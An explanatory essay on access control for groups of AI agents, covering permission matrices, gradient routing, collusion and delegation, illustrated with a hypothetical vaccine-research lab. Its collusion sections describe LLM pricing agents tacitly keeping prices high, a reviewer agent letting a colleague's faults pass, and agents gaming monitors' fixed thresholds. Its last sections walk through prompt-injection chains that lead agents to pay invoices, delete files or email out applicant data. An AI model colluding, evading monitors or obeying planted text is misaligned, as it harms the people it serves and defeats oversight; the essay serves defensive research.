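# Access control for groups of collaborating AI systems, and gradient routing as a way to enforce it

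## Background: agents that share a task, permissions, and how a neural network learns

Access control for groups of AI systems means giving each system only the tools, data and abilities it needs for its share of the work. These systems are agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, so they can take actions as well as answer questions. The central question is whether a developer can keep each agent within set limits, and whether training can build those limits into the model, so that the agent lacks an ability and does not have to be told not to use it.

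*Selective modularity*, a research agenda from 2025, proposed "subagent access control", in which the agents inside one system have different capabilities. It left open whether anyone could do this without losing too much performance. The agenda relies on gradient routing, a training method that controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Most of the experiments so far have been on single models, so any conclusions about groups are inferences.

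### How several agents come to share a task

A single agent works in steps. The language model requests a tool, such as a web search. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model picks the next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes the research feature in the company's Claude assistant, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In that system, a lead agent reads the user's question, saves a plan to memory and starts several subagents, each with one part of the question. The subagents search at the same time, each in its own context window (the text that a model can take into account at once), and send back their findings. The lead agent then merges the findings or starts more subagents. Finally, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources, and the user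 gets one answer, as if from a single assistant.

To divide the work well, the lead agent must give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. When an early version of the lead agent told its subagents little more than to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. With mid-2025 models, a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, but multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat.

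Subagents are often copies of one model. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a documentation page for the programming tool Claude Code, explains that a developer defines a subagent in a short text file. The file holds a name, a description of when to use the subagent, a list of tools, a choice of model, and a system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the model receives first. Only the name and description are required. If the file leaves out the model, the subagent runs on the same model as the main conversation, so a "reviewer" and a "debugger" may be the same network, with the same knowledge and skills but different instructions and tools.

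### Subjects, objects and rights

Operating system designers faced this problem decades ago, when many users and programs began to share one computer. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, observed that the reasons for protecting users from each other's malice or error apply just as strongly to programs. He described permissions with a table called the access matrix. Each row represents a subject, such as a user or program, and each column represents an object that subjects act on, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

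*Access Control* (Sandhu and Samarati, 1994) gives an example with three people, four files and two bank accounts. John owns File 3 and can read and write it, but he has no access to Files 2 and 4. The accounts have inquiry, credit and debit rights instead of read and write. Someone with the debit right cannot edit the balance directly, but must use a banking program that changes it only in the way a debit allows.

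A piece of software called the reference monitor enforces the matrix by checking each subject's attempt to act on an object and allowing only what the matrix permits. Subjects can also be objects, because one program may start, pause or end another, much as a lead agent does with its subagents. One person can be two subjects, with different rights, when she signs on for two different projects. Similarly, copies of a single AI model can have different rows in the matrix.

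*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives a rule for filling in the cells, called least privilege. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. The paper illustrates differing authority with an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his flights. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. The main benefit of least privilege is that an accident or error can do only as much damage as the program's permissions allow. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse.

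Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for fail-safe defaults, under which nobody has access until someone grants it. A mistake in granting permissions one by one tends to cause a refusal, which people notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to leave something open, possibly for a long time. Claude Code uses the opposite default for custom subagents. A subagent inherits all tools unless its file lists particular ones, so the developer has to choose least privilege deliberately and can easily grant too much. One sample code reviewer in Anthropic's documentation can only read and search files, while another with the same name also has Bash, a command line through which an agent can write and delete files if the other permission settings allow it.

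Even a carefully filled-in matrix controls only who may open a file. As Sandhu and Samarati point out, a user who can read a file can pass its contents to someone who cannot, without the owner knowing. Military and government systems address this with security levels, which stop information from flowing from secret files into less secret ones. Lampson found a related gap in his own rules, which gave a program no way to prevent a subordinate from cooperating with a third program, "for example, from cheating on a test". When AI agents cooperate against the interests of the people they serve, this is called collusion.

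### A vaccine-research system

Suppose a laboratory uses four subagents to help with a vaccine. The planner divides the task and assigns the parts. The biology reader reads and summarises the literature on the virus. The programmer writes the analysis code, and the reviewer checks it for errors and security holes before the programmer runs it.

Real systems assign agents similar roles. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes agents acting as a principal investigator, immunologists, biologists, machine-learning experts and a critic. Together they built a computational pipeline for designing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19. The pipeline produced 92 designs, some of which bound to newer variants in laboratory tests.

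Vaccine work is a hard case for permissions because the useful knowledge and the dangerous knowledge overlap. What a person needs to know to manufacture vaccines is partly what a person needs to know to develop biological weapons, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), and cybersecurity knowledge likewise serves attackers as well as defenders. Least privilege might lead the laboratory to a matrix like this:

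| Subagent | Virology knowledge | Cybersecurity knowledge | Code runner | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | no | no | no | no |
| Biology reader | yes | no | no | read only |
| Programmer | no | no | yes | no |
| Reviewer | no | yes | no | no |

The combinations missing from the matrix matter most. The subagent that understands attacks on computers can neither run code nor reach the internet, and the subagent that understands viruses cannot run code. The drawback is that a programmer without knowledge of virology will probably make more biological mistakes in its analysis, and a reviewer without that knowledge will probably miss them.

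The two right-hand columns are fairly easy to enforce because the code runner and the internet connection are outside the model, so a reference monitor can refuse requests to use them. The knowledge columns are harder to enforce. If all four subagents are copies of a model that learned virology and cybersecurity in training, the correct entry in both columns is "yes" in every row, whatever the laboratory wrote. To make a "no" correct, a developer has to change what the model has learned, so it matters where in the network that knowledge is stored.

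### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest model that Roland and colleagues trained has 5 billion of them. A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, processes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. One run from text to prediction is called a forward pass.

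The loss measures how bad the prediction was. Suppose the training text reads "the vaccine produced neutralising antibodies", and the model gave the last word a probability of 2%. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 3.9. At 50% the loss would be about 0.7, and at 100% it would be zero. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone went up slightly. The software computes these entries layer by layer, from the loss back towards the input, in a step called the backward pass. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new text.

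We can see this in a network with only two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its output is the input times *a* plus the input times *b*. Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 10. The forward pass gives 4 + 2 = 6, which is 4 too low, so the squared-error loss is 16. Raising either parameter by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.16, so the gradient is −16 for each. The update subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.025, both parameters go up by 0.4, the output rises to 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76.

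If we now switch off *b*, the output drops to 4.8. Researchers call this ablation, which means disabling or deleting part of a trained network to see what remains. Before the update, *a* alone gave 4, so *a* still holds 0.8, or half of the 1.6 improvement. Ordinary training spreads what a network learns over many parameters in this way, which is one reason it is hard to remove a subject from a finished model. If the update had changed only *b*, the ablation would have removed all of the improvement. Gradient routing aims for that result by choosing which parameters learn from which data.

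In real language models, the counterpart of *b* is usually a piece of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. These models are Transformers, whose layers contain two main kinds of block. Attention blocks carry information between positions in the text, which lets the model connect a pronoun to its noun. MLP blocks work on each position separately. One set of weights turns a token's list of numbers into a longer list, a simple function shrinks some entries or sets them to zero, and another set of weights returns the list to its original length. An engineer can put a second, smaller MLP beside the main one and add their outputs, as the toy network adds its two terms. The small MLP is then a module, a separate set of parameters that the operator can switch on or off. Roland and colleagues build their models this way, with one module for each restricted subject.

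Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to shape behaviour, for instance to teach a model to follow instructions. Researchers also use it to test whether an ability has been removed from a model. They fine-tune the model briefly on the removed subject and measure how much of the ability comes back. For their larger models, Roland and colleagues use 512 sequences of text, about half a million tokens in total. If the ability returns quickly, it was probably still in the weights. However, *Selective modularity* argues that even a little fine-tuning may teach a model something new, so the test can overstate how much was left.

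### Around the agent, in its habits, or in its weights

Saltzer and Schroeder mention that a computer need not provide all the protection itself, because "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" can provide some of it. They had people in mind, but the list also fits AI agents fairly well.

The fence is a boundary around the agent, enforced by software outside the model. The software may withhold the code runner from the reviewer, block a message, or have a classifier scan the output for dangerous content. These controls don't depend on the model behaving well, but they do depend on the software having no security flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that in penetration exercises on many large systems, users could write programs that obtained information without authorisation. A fence also leaves the model's knowledge intact, so it can only block that knowledge when it appears in the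 model's output.

A trained habit of refusing is closer to a contract, because it relies on the model's compliance. Developers fine-tune a model to decline certain requests, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, and the model usually does. Instructing the programmer subagent to stay away from virology also relies on compliance. The model still has the knowledge, though, and a cleverly worded prompt or further fine-tuning may bring it out. Roland and colleagues criticize refusal training, output filters and classifiers for restricting what the model outputs while leaving the underlying capability intact.

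A model's ignorance is a limit in its weights on what it can compute at all. Here "capability" means the ability to perform a particular type of task, and a model's capability profile is the set of capabilities it has. (In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, "capability" means an unforgeable ticket that grants access to an object.) The most direct way to get a chosen profile is to filter a subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. But each profile then needs its own training run, which Roland and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for the largest models. The four rows of the vaccine matrix contain three different knowledge profiles, so they would already require three models.

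A model can also acquire knowledge that was left out of its training. Roland and colleagues expect that fine-tuning with enough data and computing power would give a model part of a capability even if it had never seen the subject. A very capable model might also infer the missing knowledge from the text it is given. *Selective modularity* acknowledges this but argues that a model that has to infer the knowledge will be less effective and easier to monitor. That argument is weaker for a group, because one model can send the knowledge to another. For example, the biology reader can send the programmer a page of virology even if the programmer's weights contain none.

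## Collusion between AI systems and why it weakens controls

When the biology reader sends the programmer a page of virology, it may be doing what the laboratory wants, or it may be defeating the purpose of keeping the two apart. The message looks the same in both cases. Whether sending it counts as collusion depends on whether it serves the laboratory.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion is cooperation between agents, agreed or tacit, against the interests of the people they should be serving. When agents cooperate, what one does depends on what another does or will probably do. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, define collusion more briefly as undesired cooperative behaviour. Neither definition requires an agent to intend harm.

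*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways in which groups of agents fail: miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where the problem is that they work together well. A developer who improves teamwork to fix miscoordination may therefore make collusion easier.

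Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate and agree, as company directors do when they meet in secret to fix prices. It is tacit when they watch and match each other's moves without communicating. Researchers have also studied covert signalling, in which agents hide messages inside ordinary text.

Suppose the programmer and the reviewer in the vaccine laboratory are copies of one model, and the programmer writes a script that drops patients with missing records, which makes the vaccine look more effective than it is. The reviewer passes the script because it has the same blind spot. This is a correlated error, not collusion, because the reviewer would have passed the same script from anybody. If both agents had instead been misled by a database with wrong entries, it would be a common failure, in which a single outside fault misleads everyone who relies on the same source.

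Suppose the reviewer does detect the fault. The planner scores both agents on how quickly they finish the work, and over many tasks each has come to let the other's shortcuts pass. If the reviewer lets the fault pass for this reason, the agents are colluding tacitly. The collusion becomes explicit if the programmer asks the reviewer to overlook the fault and the reviewer agrees. The agents would use the same channel for ordinary cooperation, such as the reviewer explaining how to fix the script.

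For the laboratory, a shared blind spot can be as damaging as collusion. Say the programmer makes a serious mistake in 10% of its scripts. If the reviewer independently misses 10% of those mistakes, 1% of scripts go through with a serious mistake. If it shares the programmer's blind spot and misses all of them, 10% do. A reviewer built on another model might fix the blind spot, while collusion calls for changing how the planner scores the agents or what each can see of the other.

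Collusion is hard to tell apart from a shared blind spot from the outside. Idowu and colleagues regard this as the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems, because shared training data and similar designs can make agents act alike without coordination. One audit they suggest is to replay an interaction under changed conditions, for example with communication partly removed. The laboratory could give the reviewer the same faulty script under a stranger's name. If the reviewer rejects the stranger's script but passes its colleague's, that suggests collusion. If it passes both, a blind spot is more likely. The test isn't conclusive, because a model might recognise its own style of code whatever name is on it.

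### The argument from collusion

The case for worrying about collusion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many controls on groups of agents depend on one agent checking another, or on different agents holding different permissions.
2. Agents can coordinate, even if their developer gave them no way to communicate.
3. Agents sometimes have a reason to coordinate against the people they serve.
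4. So a group can sometimes do what nobody allowed any of its members to do.

The vaccine laboratory fits the first premise. Its reviewer is there to catch the programmer's mistakes, and its permission matrix keeps knowledge of computer attacks away from the programmer, which can run code. If the reviewer shares that knowledge, the two agents together have both the knowledge and the ability to run code, which the matrix is meant to keep separate. But the premise doesn't cover every control. If the laboratory disconnects the whole system from the internet, the agents can't get around the barrier by cooperating unless they find a flaw in it.

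Much of the evidence for the second and third premises comes from economics. Markets suit experiments on collusion because economists can calculate what competing firms would do and compare it with what the agents did. Hammond and colleagues' case studies of collusion also include a real market, German retail petrol, where algorithms set prices.

Market experiments can show that agents coordinate without being told to, but they can't show that agents would turn against their own operator. A pricing agent that keeps prices high serves its owner well and harms the customers, whom competition is supposed to protect.

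### Pricing agents in simulated markets

In the standard experiment, two firms sell similar products. In each round, both firms choose a price, customers respond, and each firm learns both prices and its own sales and profit. Economists call this a repeated Bertrand market.

In the version that later studies used, each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that charges *p* sells 100 × A / (A + B + 1) units, where A is *e* raised to the power 4(2 − *p*) and B is the same expression for its rival's price. When both firms charge the Nash price, 1.473, each earns about 22.3 per round, and neither could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. Their combined profit is highest when both charge the monopoly price, 1.925, and each then earns about 33.7 per round.

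A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.925 earns about 40.7, and the rival's earnings fall to 17.1. The cut brings in an extra 7.0, but only once. If the rival then returns to the Nash price for good, the firm loses about 11.4 in every later round. A firm that cares about future profits and expects retaliation can therefore have a selfish reason to keep its price high, even without an agreement.

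In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can arrive at this outcome unaided. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in each situation. They learned to charge more than the Nash price and to punish a price cut with several rounds of low prices before gradually raising them again. Sceptics doubted that this would happen among real firms, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

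Language models don't need that training because they are already trained on large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market. Each agent received the last 100 rounds of market history, its own notes from the previous round, and instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a computer. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

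The experiment compared two sets of instructions that differed in a few lines. One set repeated that long-term profit was important, and the other mentioned that a lower price could raise sales. Each set had 21 runs of 300 rounds. Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the Nash price with both sets, and the firms' total profit came close to the monopoly level with the profit-focused wording. Results were similar with unequal firms, different pricing agents facing each other, and the newer model GPT-5.2.

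High prices alone don't prove that the agents were coordinating. Two cautious copies of GPT-4 might independently choose high prices, which would again be a correlated error. Fish and colleagues therefore looked at how prices moved. An agent tended to raise its price after its rival did, and to lower it after its rival made a cut. This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, but also with a firm simply responding sensibly to the market, because a rival's higher price makes a higher price more profitable.

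Their other test is more persuasive. They took a finished run back to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with notes that expressed concern about a price war, and ran the next step again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. So the agents' prices depended at least partly on the expectation of retaliation.

These findings may not fully apply to other models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found a weaker effect. With the profit-focused wording, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other wording, the average price was below the Nash level, so the wording still mattered.

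Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the Nash level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level. The strongest remedy was adding a third seller that priced at random, which pushed prices below the Nash benchmark for a market with such a seller. These are preliminary results from one model, but they suggest that changing the incentives or the participants works better than warning the agents.

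### Written rules and enforced rules

Agents can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin et al., 2024) studied this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total supply determines the price. There were two firms and two products, and each firm could make one product more cheaply. The agents couldn't communicate, yet each came to specialise in one product and left the other largely to its rival.

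*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used this market to compare three ways of governing agents. In the ungoverned regime, the agents simply maximised profit. In the constitutional regime, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion and market division. In the institutional regime, a separate program monitored the market data and penalised suspicious patterns. Each regime had 90 runs, 15 in each of six configurations. In three configurations, both firms ran on the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three, they ran on different models.

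The researchers graded each run by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the Nash outcome. They measured dominance by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. In the market Lin and colleagues described, competing firms would make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, for a dominance score of about 0.54. Lin's agents often settled at roughly 80 and 5, for a score of about 0.89. Their specialisation was more than three times the Nash level, enough for tier 4, the most severe.

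| Regime | Mean tier (0 to 4) | Runs in tier 3 or 4 | Runs in tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Constitutional | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Institutional | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference overall, and with two GPT-5 Mini agents the mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The enforced rules lowered the mean tier in all six configurations.

Penalties escalated from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and finally to suspension. Firms could also earn their way back to good standing. The reasoning is that the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If market division brings in an extra $100 per round and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must cost the firm at least $400.

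I would be careful about how much to read into the improvement, for two reasons that concern the measurements.

The monitoring program looked for dominance and specialisation, which also determined the tier. Agents could have lowered their scores by avoiding the patterns that brought fines while still coordinating in some other way. The paper warns that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

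Market division also doesn't necessarily hurt buyers. In Lin's market, the price of a product is 100 minus half the total supply. If one firm makes 80 units and the other makes 5, the total is 85 and the price would be about 57.5. Competing firms would supply about 73 units, at a price of about 63.3. Specialisation may be a sign that two firms have stopped competing for the same customers, but it doesn't measure how much buyers are harmed.

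### From rival firms to subagents

These experiments support the second premise fairly well, that agents built on language models can settle into a pattern that suits them all without exchanging a message. The third premise, that they sometimes have a reason to do so, is harder to apply to subagents. A pricing agent has an obvious reason, because it is instructed to maximise profit and high prices are profitable, but the reviewer in the vaccine laboratory has no profit to maximise.

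The programmer and the reviewer might still have a reason to collude because of how the developer scores them, even if neither is hostile to the laboratory. If the planner counts a task as a success whenever the reviewer approves the code, both agents do better when the reviewer approves everything. Training could strengthen this habit if it rewards the agents together for finished work.

Some conditions that help cartels are weaker among subagents. According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easier when a small group meets repeatedly, when its members can observe and punish one another, and when outsiders monitor them poorly. A team of four is small, but a subagent that keeps no memory between tasks can't punish another for what it did in an earlier task, so the threat of retaliation that supported high prices in the experiments would mostly disappear. Subagents that keep notes or work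 together for a long time are more like competing sellers in a market.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

The researcher Eric Drexler thinks collusion is a real but avoidable danger. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adapted from a chapter of his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish systems far more capable than people. His answer is to divide large tasks among many systems with different jobs. Some systems propose plans and others criticise them. People choose between the plans with help from AI advisers, and other systems carry out the chosen plans or monitor the work.

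Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposites that disrupt it. The last column here applies them to the vaccine laboratory.

| | Easier | Harder | Vaccine laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Few | Many | Four |
| Effect of a defector | Collusion works without full participation | One defector ruins it | Only one reviewer checks the code |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Possibly copies of one model |
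| Communication | Free between any pair | Limited to a few channels | The laboratory can decide |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible | The laboratory can decide |
| Common knowledge | Agents know the conditions they share | Agents lack this knowledge | Same training, separate prompts |

The argument relies largely on having many critics that decide independently. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if ten critics all stay silent, and each has an 80% chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is about 11%. A critic is also less likely to stay silent if it is scored on the faults it exposes.

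Drexler adds that these arrangements are good engineering anyway. Competing proposals tend to improve the answers, varied critics catch more unintentional mistakes, and limited communication reduces unwanted dependencies. A developer therefore doesn't always have to sacrifice usefulness to get the protection. Drexler concludes that people could use even untrusted systems to work on AI safety problems, since a group can be more trustworthy than its members.

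If the argument succeeds, it shows that someone could design a group that resists collusion, but not that the groups developers build today do so. Claude Code's custom subagents, for example, are copies of one model by default, and a small team of copies meets several of the conditions that make collusion easier.

### When the agents share weights or training

Copies are the hardest case for Drexler's argument. If all ten critics are the same model and receive much the same information, they will tend to make the same decision. The chance that all stay silent is then much closer to 80% than to 11%, and adding more copies hardly helps. A copy also has an unusually good way to predict the others, because it can work out what it would do in their place. Two copies might therefore coordinate without a message, a shared history or any threat of punishment.

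Using different models would reduce this problem, but perhaps less than it seems. Idowu and colleagues note that agents built on the same underlying model are more likely to settle on the same Schelling point, a choice that agents arrive at without communicating because each expects the others to pick it. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may also share expectations about how other agents behave, which could produce a milder version of the same effect.

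Evidence conflicts on whether mixing different models reduces collusion. In the Cournot experiment, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, and the highest ungoverned tier, 3.60, came from a mixed pair, GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and others in which more agents and a greater variety of algorithms reduced collusion.

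These results may be compatible. The Cournot study varied which company made the model, but both agents still had the same job and the same instruction to maximise profit. Drexler's proposal relies on more than a change of developer, including larger numbers of agents and opposed goals. Garra's random seller is closer to his proposal, since it took no part in keeping prices high and its presence was enough to stop them staying high. None of these studies used a large group with proposers and critics, so his central claim remains untested.

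A more general objection is that if all the agents would gain more by cooperating with each other than by exposing each other, very capable agents may find a way to cooperate that the designer didn't foresee. Drexler's design tries to remove that shared gain by giving some agents opposing goals. This works only if training gives them those goals. A critic instructed to find faults may still behave like every other copy of its model when the stakes are high.

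Some restrictions would work even on copies. The laboratory can treat agreement among five copies as one opinion. It can also limit what the copies tell each other, so that they can't coordinate on anything they would have to learn during the task. Restarting a saved copy many times with slightly different information and comparing its answers makes a consistent deception harder to maintain. Giving copies different capabilities would not necessarily give them different goals.

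### What human anti-collusion rules can offer

People have tried to prevent human collusion for centuries, and Idowu and colleagues sort the methods into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design, and governance. They then look for an equivalent of each for AI agents. Their work is mostly conceptual, and they haven't tested the full set of proposals.

Sanctions make collusion unprofitable. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for coordinating their prices. Developers can sanction a learning program by lowering its reward during training. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and others in which Q-learning agents lost reward whenever they priced above the market average, and collusion approached zero as the penalty grew. Besides using access control as a precaution against collusion, an operator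 can punish agents that collude by withdrawing permissions, such as access to a tool or to shared memory.

Leniency works by setting cartel members against each other. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel. A platform could similarly protect the first agent to report a scheme, or offer other agents a bounty for detecting one. But an agent can report only what it can recognise, and agents that have drifted into tacit collusion may have no internal state that corresponds to knowing about it. Bounties also give agents a reason to make false accusations, or to take turns colluding and confessing.

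Penalties face a different problem because AI agents have no stable identity. A company is still the same company after a fine, but a developer can copy, restart or slightly change a model with almost no effort, and it isn't clear whether the new version should inherit the old one's record. It also isn't clear whom to punish, since the harmful pattern may come from the interaction of several agents, or from a training decision by a company that never deployed them. The fines in the Cournot experiment avoided these difficulties because both firms lasted for the whole game and had instructions to care about profit, whereas a subagent that exists for ten minutes has little to lose from a fine.

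Monitoring carries over more easily, because an operator can record every message and action, which no regulator could do with people. But the recordings don't show whether two agents coordinated or merely think alike, and when the task is of a new kind, people may not know what honest behaviour to compare them with. If the overseers are AI models too, they may join in the collusion.

Market design probably suits subagents best, since a single developer usually controls the whole system. European regulators once got container shipping companies to stop announcing intended price rises, because the announcements helped the companies coordinate. A developer can likewise hide agents' identities from one another, delay what they learn about each other's actions, or change the members of a team from task to task. But most of these measures also hinder useful teamwork. If the laboratory cuts the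 channel between its programmer and reviewer, they can't agree to hide a mistake, but the reviewer also can't explain how to fix it.

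## Permissions on tools, data and messages

A developer can leave the channel between two agents open and have ordinary software check what each agent tries to do, so that neither can open a file outside its permissions.

### One request, from sign-in to log

Suppose a researcher at the vaccine laboratory asks whether trial patients over 65 produced fewer antibodies than younger ones. The planner decides that the question needs one analysis and gives it to the programmer.

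Before any of this, the researcher signs in and receives a token, a small digital record that other programs can check for forgery. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes building agent credentials on OpenID Connect, a common sign-in standard whose tokens already carry information about the user. The agents also need their own identities. If the programmer agent reused the researcher's token, the log would show her name beside everything it did. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who apply current web standards to agents unchanged end up with either this kind of impersonation or permanent keys that grant far too much access, and both make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

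The researcher then delegates, lending the planner some of her own permissions for this task. She might let it read the antibody table and run analysis code for one hour. The planner in turn delegates to the programmer. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for lending access, is designed for a single step with a person present to consent, but here there are two steps, and the researcher may be absent for the second. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would forbid any agent to pass on more permissions than it holds and would require a check of the whole chain of delegation. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would similarly require every step to be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a human. No standard format for such chains existed when *AI Identity* appeared in April 2026.

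In the laboratory's matrix, the planner has no right to run code, so under the proposed rule it can't pass that right to the programmer. The laboratory could give the planner the right to hand over the code runner but not to use it, or send the researcher's grant straight to the programmer. Either way, the programmer should get only the permissions that are both in the researcher's grant and allowed by the programmer's own row. If the researcher carelessly included internet access, the programmer still wouldn't get it.

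The programmer now writes a script and asks to use the code runner, and the reference monitor checks the request against the laboratory's rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule covers one tool and sets conditions on the details of the call. For example, the laboratory might allow the file reader only for the antibody table and forbid any change to patient records. Progent applies the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and blocks every call that matches neither, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an error message with the reason, so the agent can try another way.

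If the call passes, the software runs the script, returns the result and logs the request, the rule that allowed it and the chain of delegation. The software must keep checking permissions during the task, because the researcher may withdraw hers partway through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a check at the start of a long task misses later changes, and that subagents may keep running after someone has shut down their supervisor.

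Someone also has to write the rules, which is harder for a language model than for an ordinary program. A developer can work out from an ordinary program's code which files it needs, but a language model "represents all possible programs at once", as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) puts it. Progent uses a language model to draft the rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more about the task. Planted text could mislead the model that drafts the rules, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the revised rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. Revisions that widen the rules in this way need approval, while narrower ones take effect at once. In tests, only 6% of revisions widened the rules.

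A developer could instead tell the model who may see what. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with databases, giving each model a user's permissions and a question that it had to answer or refuse. Without worked examples, GPT-4o-mini refused about 71% of the forbidden questions in one dataset and 76% in the other. Adding a second call to the model to check the first call's query against the permissions raised these figures to 86% and 95%. Longer and more complex policies made every method less reliable. Newer models would probably do better, but the researchers produced the correct answers with a simple program that looked up the permissions, so there is a fair case for using such a program instead of a model.

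### The confused deputy

The reference monitor can still approve the wrong request if the agent has a right that the person behind the request lacks. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant for everybody's salary. Her cell for the personnel database is empty in the access matrix, but the assistant has access because it needs the database for administrative work. If the assistant runs the query with its own rights, she gets the salaries. A chain of delegation helps because the software can check her row as well as the assistant's.

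*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses phone apps to distinguish a confused deputy from collusion. If an app that isn't allowed to see the phone's location gets it through the settings app, which has permission, the settings app is a confused deputy. Two apps collude if one can read the mail password, the other can reach the internet, and they combine these permissions to send the password out.

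Among AI agents, the misleading request often comes from an outsider. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, email or file, hoping a model will treat it as an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user lets a lead agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access. Someone has planted a payment request in one of the messages. The lead agent passes the request to a finance subagent but leaves out the read-only limit. The subagent has valid credentials, so the payment service pays.

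The same could happen in the vaccine laboratory. Suppose the biology reader finds a page with a planted instruction to delete old trial files. The reader can't delete anything, but it copies the instruction into its summary, and the planner pastes that summary into its instructions to the programmer, which can run code. To the programmer, the planted instruction looks like any other request from the planner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

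Protecting each agent separately doesn't solve this. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits an agent into two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls before any outside data arrives. The quarantined model reads the outside data and has no tools. Planted text can corrupt the quarantined model's summary, but it can't add a tool call to the program, which is already written.

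In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents of this kind. The user asked them to send a summary of some job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the lead agent both followed their original programs, but the lead agent's message to the notification agent included the summary with the planted text in it. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole message as the user's request and wrote a program that sent the email as well as the Slack message.

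The researchers also give a short proof that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, and the agents can put tool results into their messages freely, some request will let untrusted data change what an agent does. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message into an instruction and data, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. The notification agent would get an instruction to send the enclosed text to the enclosed name. The software would reject any instruction whose wording depends on a tool's output.

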